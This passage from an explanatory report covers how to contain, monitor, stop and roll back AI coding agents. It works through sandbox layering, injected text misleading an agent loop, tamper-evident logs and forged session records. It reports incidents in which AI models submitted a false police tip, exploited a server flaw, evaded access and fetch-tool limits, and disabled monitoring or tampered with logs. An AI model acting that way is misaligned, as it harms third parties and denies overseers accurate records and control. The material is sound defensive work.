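Failure probabilities also multiply only when the layers can stop the same attack. Red Hat tested one copy of a coding agent in a virtual machine, one in OpenShell, and one in OpenShell inside a virtual machine. The testers ran the attack commands themselves, so the results did not depend on whether a model would refuse to run them.

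| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out over the network | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Using a kernel flaw to alter another container's files | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Only the combination stopped both attacks, which is a good reason to use it, but each layer stopped only one of them. The virtual machine doesn't inspect network traffic, so adding it to OpenShell doesn't make secrets less likely to leave through an approved site. The test used only one attack of each kind, and Red Hat sells one of the two layers.

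The two layers could also have failed together, because in the July version of OpenShell the supervisor and the agent shared the virtual machine's kernel. An attacker who took over that kernel might have switched off the network checks and sent the secrets out without escaping from the virtual machine. Red Hat's kernel attack didn't work inside the virtual machine, so the test didn't show whether a different attack could have.

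Shared faults are often harder to see than a token. Services can depend on the same kernel or library, and one person may have written all their policies. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that its layers are not fully independent. If the first layer misidentifies a message's sender, later layers may trust the message too much. The later layers recheck what they receive, so such an error is less likely to get through, but it still can.

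The joint guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. Copies of the same language model would be poor approvers because they share weaknesses. Two different models would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, and a fixed rule would add a check that persuasive text could not influence.

### Does division create new weaknesses?

Every connection between services gives an attacker something else to probe. The joint guidance warns that each component of an agent system widens the attack surface. If all seven of Maya's services listened for HTTP requests on her machine, any local program could try to call them.

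Parts of a single process can reach one another without a connection. Seven separate services could have 42 one-way links, but the diagram has only 12, half of them from the control plane. Separate services also don't have to use HTTP over the network. With Docker, OpenShell connects the supervisor and the sandbox through a Unix socket, and they still authenticate each other. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, the gateway passes its own process ID to the virtual machine driver so that the driver can reject calls from other local programs.

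The objection is stronger where a service uses a network port. NVIDIA warns that any local program can connect directly to services that OpenShell exposes from a sandbox on the loopback address. Network ports therefore suit the gateway best, because it has remote users, and the broker and control plane least.

Privilege separation added about 3,000 lines to OpenSSH's existing 44,000, and more code can mean more bugs. But it removed special rights from most of the server's code. By Provos and colleagues' line counts, the server had about 8,400 privileged lines, 65% fewer than the roughly 24,000 it would have had without the monitor and its interface. The developers also had to define clearer interfaces between subsystems, which made the existing code easier to review.

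An agent system might gain less from being divided than OpenSSH did, because it has more parts and no fixed order of steps. It can also fail in new ways. For example, when a problem with the supervisor makes OpenShell freeze the agent, Maya's files are safe, but her work stops.

Another objection is that custom components tend to fail first, as Anthropic's network proxy and Docker's credential broker did. OpenSSH avoided much of this risk by relying on the process separation that Unix kernels already provided. An agent's designer can likewise use existing kernels, virtual machines and encryption software, and write new code only for the policy.

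That policy code makes the most important decisions, but it is still new. OpenShell is a young project, and NVIDIA moved its supervisor out of the sandbox within about six months. Provos and colleagues suggest that more people will examine a monitor if many programs reuse it, which partly addresses the problem. A small team would usually do better to adopt a widely used supervisor than to write its own.

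### Text still passes between the parts

Li and colleagues object that walls around an agent don't protect what happens inside it. NemoClaw's failure to separate its users supports them.

The counts for Maya's system are based on the assumption that the uncompromised parts keep working correctly. An agent loop may not, because it reads test results from the tool worker and reports from the subagent worker. If an attacker compromises either worker and uses it to return text that misleads the loop, the attacker can also use the loop's authority.

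| Compromised part | Loop ignores hostile text | Loop obeys hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | 8 | 8 |
| Gateway | 5 | 5 |
| Agent loop | 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 4 | 4 |
| Credential broker | 2 | 4 |
| Tool worker | 1 | 4 |
| Subagent worker | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 33 |

An attacker could expose the same four assets without capturing any part of the system, by writing a bug report that misleads the subagent and then the loop. Li and colleagues are therefore right that separate processes do not stop hostile text. But the division still keeps Maya's home folder, SSH keys, browser session and colleagues' sessions out of a misled loop's reach, whereas a misled agent with a shell in the single process could reach all eight assets.

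Further reducing the number of assets a misled loop can reach requires rules about the text it reads. The harness could accept only a file name and an error code from the subagent. A policy based on the origin of inputs, like *AgentKernel*'s, could withhold the cloud key once the loop had read anything from outside the team. A misled loop could then reach three assets instead of four, and Maya would have to approve the upload herself.

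## How can an owner see, stop and undo what an agent did?

Dividing a system limits what a misled agent can reach, but damage within those limits can keep growing until someone notices. On 18 July 2026, during an Anthropic test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam.

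The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of their fetch tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

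Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model had instructions never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A proxy that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked every test task that needed a form. Anthropic instead suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

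### How damage grows with time

If an agent does harm at a steady rate *r*, the harm that remains is:

remaining harm = *r* × (*t*(notice) + *t*(stop)) − *u*

Here *t*(notice) is the time until someone notices, *t*(stop) is the time then needed to stop the agent, and *u* is the harm the owner can undo. Suppose an agent corrupts 20 customer records a minute and takes two minutes to stop. The owner will have 640 bad records if they notice after 30 minutes and 9,640 if they notice after eight hours. Stopping the agent a minute sooner would save only 20 records, so faster detection matters far more here.

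Some harm doesn't follow this pattern. An agent may delete a database in a second, before anyone can notice and respond. A stolen key can cause more harm after the agent stops than before.

### Searching millions of transcripts

An incident can easily stay hidden, even when a company searches for it. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done, from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January.

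Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as serious. A person would need about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts at one minute each, so a search of this size needs an automatic reviewer. But when Claude reviews a transcript, it may overlook the same things it overlooked when it acted.

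A search after the fact can't prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have caught the false tip, because internet access was expected in that test. To catch a case like that, a monitor has to check whether the action suits the task.

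### Records the agent can't change

An agent's own record is not independent evidence of what it did. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits of recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. An honest agent's record can also be wrong, because it may repeat a tool's false report that an action succeeded.

A separate service should therefore keep the log, and the supervisor should write to it as it handles each request. The log should be append-only, so the supervisor can add entries but can't change or delete them. Useful entries also name the credential used, the rule that allowed the action and the user who requested it. In the credential-broker flaw, Docker's log recorded that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key.

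A common way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash function *H* computes a short fingerprint of its input, and each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *record*ₙ)

If someone alters a record, its fingerprint and all later ones change. An intruder who controls the log could recompute them, so the service has to send its latest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't alter. If it does this once a minute, the intruder can rewrite only about the last minute of records without leaving evidence.

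Airlock, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential machines, also anchors its log in an append-only ledger outside both. The supervisor's machine records every file and network operation it serves, and it records a new HTTPS connection before opening it. The ledger issues receipts for the records it receives. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine, an auditor with a current, genuine copy of the ledger can detect changes to records already anchored there.

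This protection covers only records written before an attacker takes control of the supervisor's machine. After that, the attacker can write false records. The ledger can also restore only as much of a deleted record as it holds. If it holds only a fingerprint, it can prove that the record existed but can't restore it.

### What a virtual machine hides

Companies often install endpoint detection software to check employees' computers for suspicious programs and files, but it can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

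| Source of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | The stated reasons and requested tool calls | The agent may be able to rewrite it |
| A sensor inside the virtual machine | Programs, files and memory | An agent that controls the machine's kernel can disable it |
| The supervisor's log | Requests that cross the boundary | It misses work done entirely inside |
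| The receiving service's records | What actually arrived | The agent's owner may have no access to them |

An owner who needs live monitoring can place a sensor inside the machine and send its reports to a log outside. If the reports stop without explanation, the supervisor can freeze the machine. An owner without a sensor can still learn a good deal from the supervisor's log, since most harm to the outside world has to cross the machine's boundary. However, a log entry may show only an authorised request. For example, the record of the false tip would look like any other form submission unless it included the tip's text.

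### Stopping everything the agent started

Li and colleagues found that a coding agent can report a task as stopped while its process keeps running, because the task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process. For example, a harness may start a shell, which then starts a test server. If the harness ends only the shell, the server can keep running.

Unix can send a stop signal to a whole process group, but a program can leave its group. Linux control groups, which containers use, are stricter because a new process starts in its parent's group and the host can prevent it from moving to another. The kernel can then freeze or end every process in the group together. The harness should report success only after checking that the group is empty.

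Ending these processes doesn't stop work that the agent started elsewhere, such as a container it requested from Docker or a job on a cloud server, so the supervisor needs a list of such work. It also has to revoke the agent's credentials, because someone may have copied them.

A revoked token may keep working until it expires if the service checks tokens without contacting their issuer, as it can with macaroons and Biscuit tokens. A thief could use a newly issued one-hour token for almost an hour, but a five-minute token for five minutes at most. Short-lived tokens need frequent renewal, so if the issuer fails, legitimate agents soon lose access too. A credential broker avoids part of the delay in revocation because it can immediately stop adding a secret to requests, provided the secret hasn't leaked.

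An owner could stop a compromised agent in this order:

1. Freeze the sandbox, including all subagents, so that its memory remains available for investigation.
2. Block its network access and tell the broker to stop using its secrets.
3. Revoke the tokens of the agent and its subagents.
4. Cancel jobs and containers that it started outside the sandbox.
5. Copy the logs and the sandbox's state, then end the processes and check that none remain.

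These controls should run outside the sandbox and not depend on the model. If an attacker has misled an agent, asking that agent to stop its own subagents would let the attacker influence whether they stop.

### What a checkpoint can restore

A checkpoint is a saved state the owner can return to. Copying the whole sandbox at every checkpoint would take too much space, so many systems store only what changed since the last one. If a sandbox holds 20 gigabytes and the agent changes 50 megabytes between checkpoints, 100 checkpoints add about 5 gigabytes instead of 2,000.

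A full checkpoint has to cover the files, the running processes and the agent's message list. If the owner restores only the files, the message list may still show a repair as complete after the restore has undone it. According to Li and colleagues, the documented checkpoints in the agents they studied restore code and conversation, but no product's documentation describes a way to suspend a live run. An owner who goes back to an earlier checkpoint may therefore have to restart servers and rerun unfinished commands.

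Owners also need to keep checkpoints for longer than it takes to discover a problem. An owner who kept them for seven days would have no clean copy to restore after a fault that went unnoticed for 81 days. Restoring an older copy also removes all the good work done since, but separate checkpoints for each project or task reduce that loss.

An attacker can also misuse restoration, because an old checkpoint may contain a flaw the owner has since repaired or a permission they have withdrawn. The list of revoked permissions should therefore stay outside the sandbox, where restoring a checkpoint can't change it. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that Airlock's hardware protections don't by themselves prevent someone from replacing stored data with an older version. Owners who need that guarantee must protect the storage separately.

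### Messages, payments and other irreversible actions

Restoring a sandbox reverses changes inside it but doesn't affect what other people or services have received.

| Action | After restoring the sandbox | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | The old file returns | Usually nothing more |
| Delete a cloud database | The database is still missing | Restore a separate backup |
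| Send a payment | The recipient still has the money | Ask for a refund |
| Send an email | The recipient still has the message | Send a correction |
| Publish a password | Others may have copied it | Change the password and look for misuse |

A refund or a correction is a compensating action, which reduces the harm but may cost money or depend on someone else's cooperation. The best time to control an irreversible action is therefore before it happens. The first solutions that Li and colleagues list for the gaps they found include checkpoint systems and checks that decide whether to allow irreversible actions.

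One possible check gives the agent a budget for each kind of irreversible action. If the agent may perform action *i* at most *n*ᵢ times, and each use can cost at most *c*ᵢ, the total loss is limited to:

loss ≤ *n*₁*c*₁ + *n*₂*c*₂ + …

For example, an agent that may make three payments of up to $50 can lose at most $150 before it needs approval. As with tokens, the supervisor has to keep one total for the whole tree of agents.

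A budget works well for payments, which have a known maximum, but badly when a single action can cause unlimited harm. A limit of one public post wouldn't protect an owner whose agent published a customer database in that post. Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and this isn't always clear from a web request, since submitting a form might save a draft or send a tip to the police.

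Delaying some actions gives the owner time to cancel them. For example, the supervisor could hold outgoing email for ten minutes. This would suit a newsletter better than an urgent support request, and it helps only if someone or something checks the message during that time.

### Notes, schedules and saved sessions

An attack can survive both stopping the agent and restoring a checkpoint. Anthropic says an injection could persist in product memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the stored state of scheduled agents. A checkpoint of the project folder may not cover the agent's memory, which is often stored elsewhere, or a schedule kept by the host.

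Saved sessions are a particular risk because they record who wrote each message. In Li and colleagues' tests, forged records loaded as messages from the user, and a reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode could treat such a message as the user's permission.

The repair is to verify a record's origin before loading it. The harness can give each record a code:

*code*ₙ = HMAC(*K*, *session*, *n*, *code*ₙ₋₁, *record*ₙ)

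The secret key *K* stays with the supervisor, because an agent that could read it could forge the codes. The supervisor recomputes the codes before resuming a session. Any record that was changed, moved or taken from another session will fail the check. The supervisor also has to store the latest code separately, or an attacker could delete records from the end of the session undetected. Records that fail should stay out of the model's input until someone has examined them.

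A valid code proves where a record came from, but the record's contents may still be unsafe. If text on a web page leads the agent to save a harmful note, the harness will sign that note like any other, so each note also needs a trust label like those in *AgentKernel*. Anthropic expects wider use of classifiers that check stored text at the start of a session.

Suppose Maya discovers at 15:00 that a bug report misled her agent at 14:10. Restoring the 14:00 checkpoint would recover her project folder. She would still have to check the agent's memory and schedules for anything added after 14:10, and remove any bad file the agent had uploaded. She could use the supervisor's log to find which uploads to check. The bug report would still be in her mail, so she should also remove or block it before restarting the agent. Otherwise, the agent could read it again and repeat the mistake.
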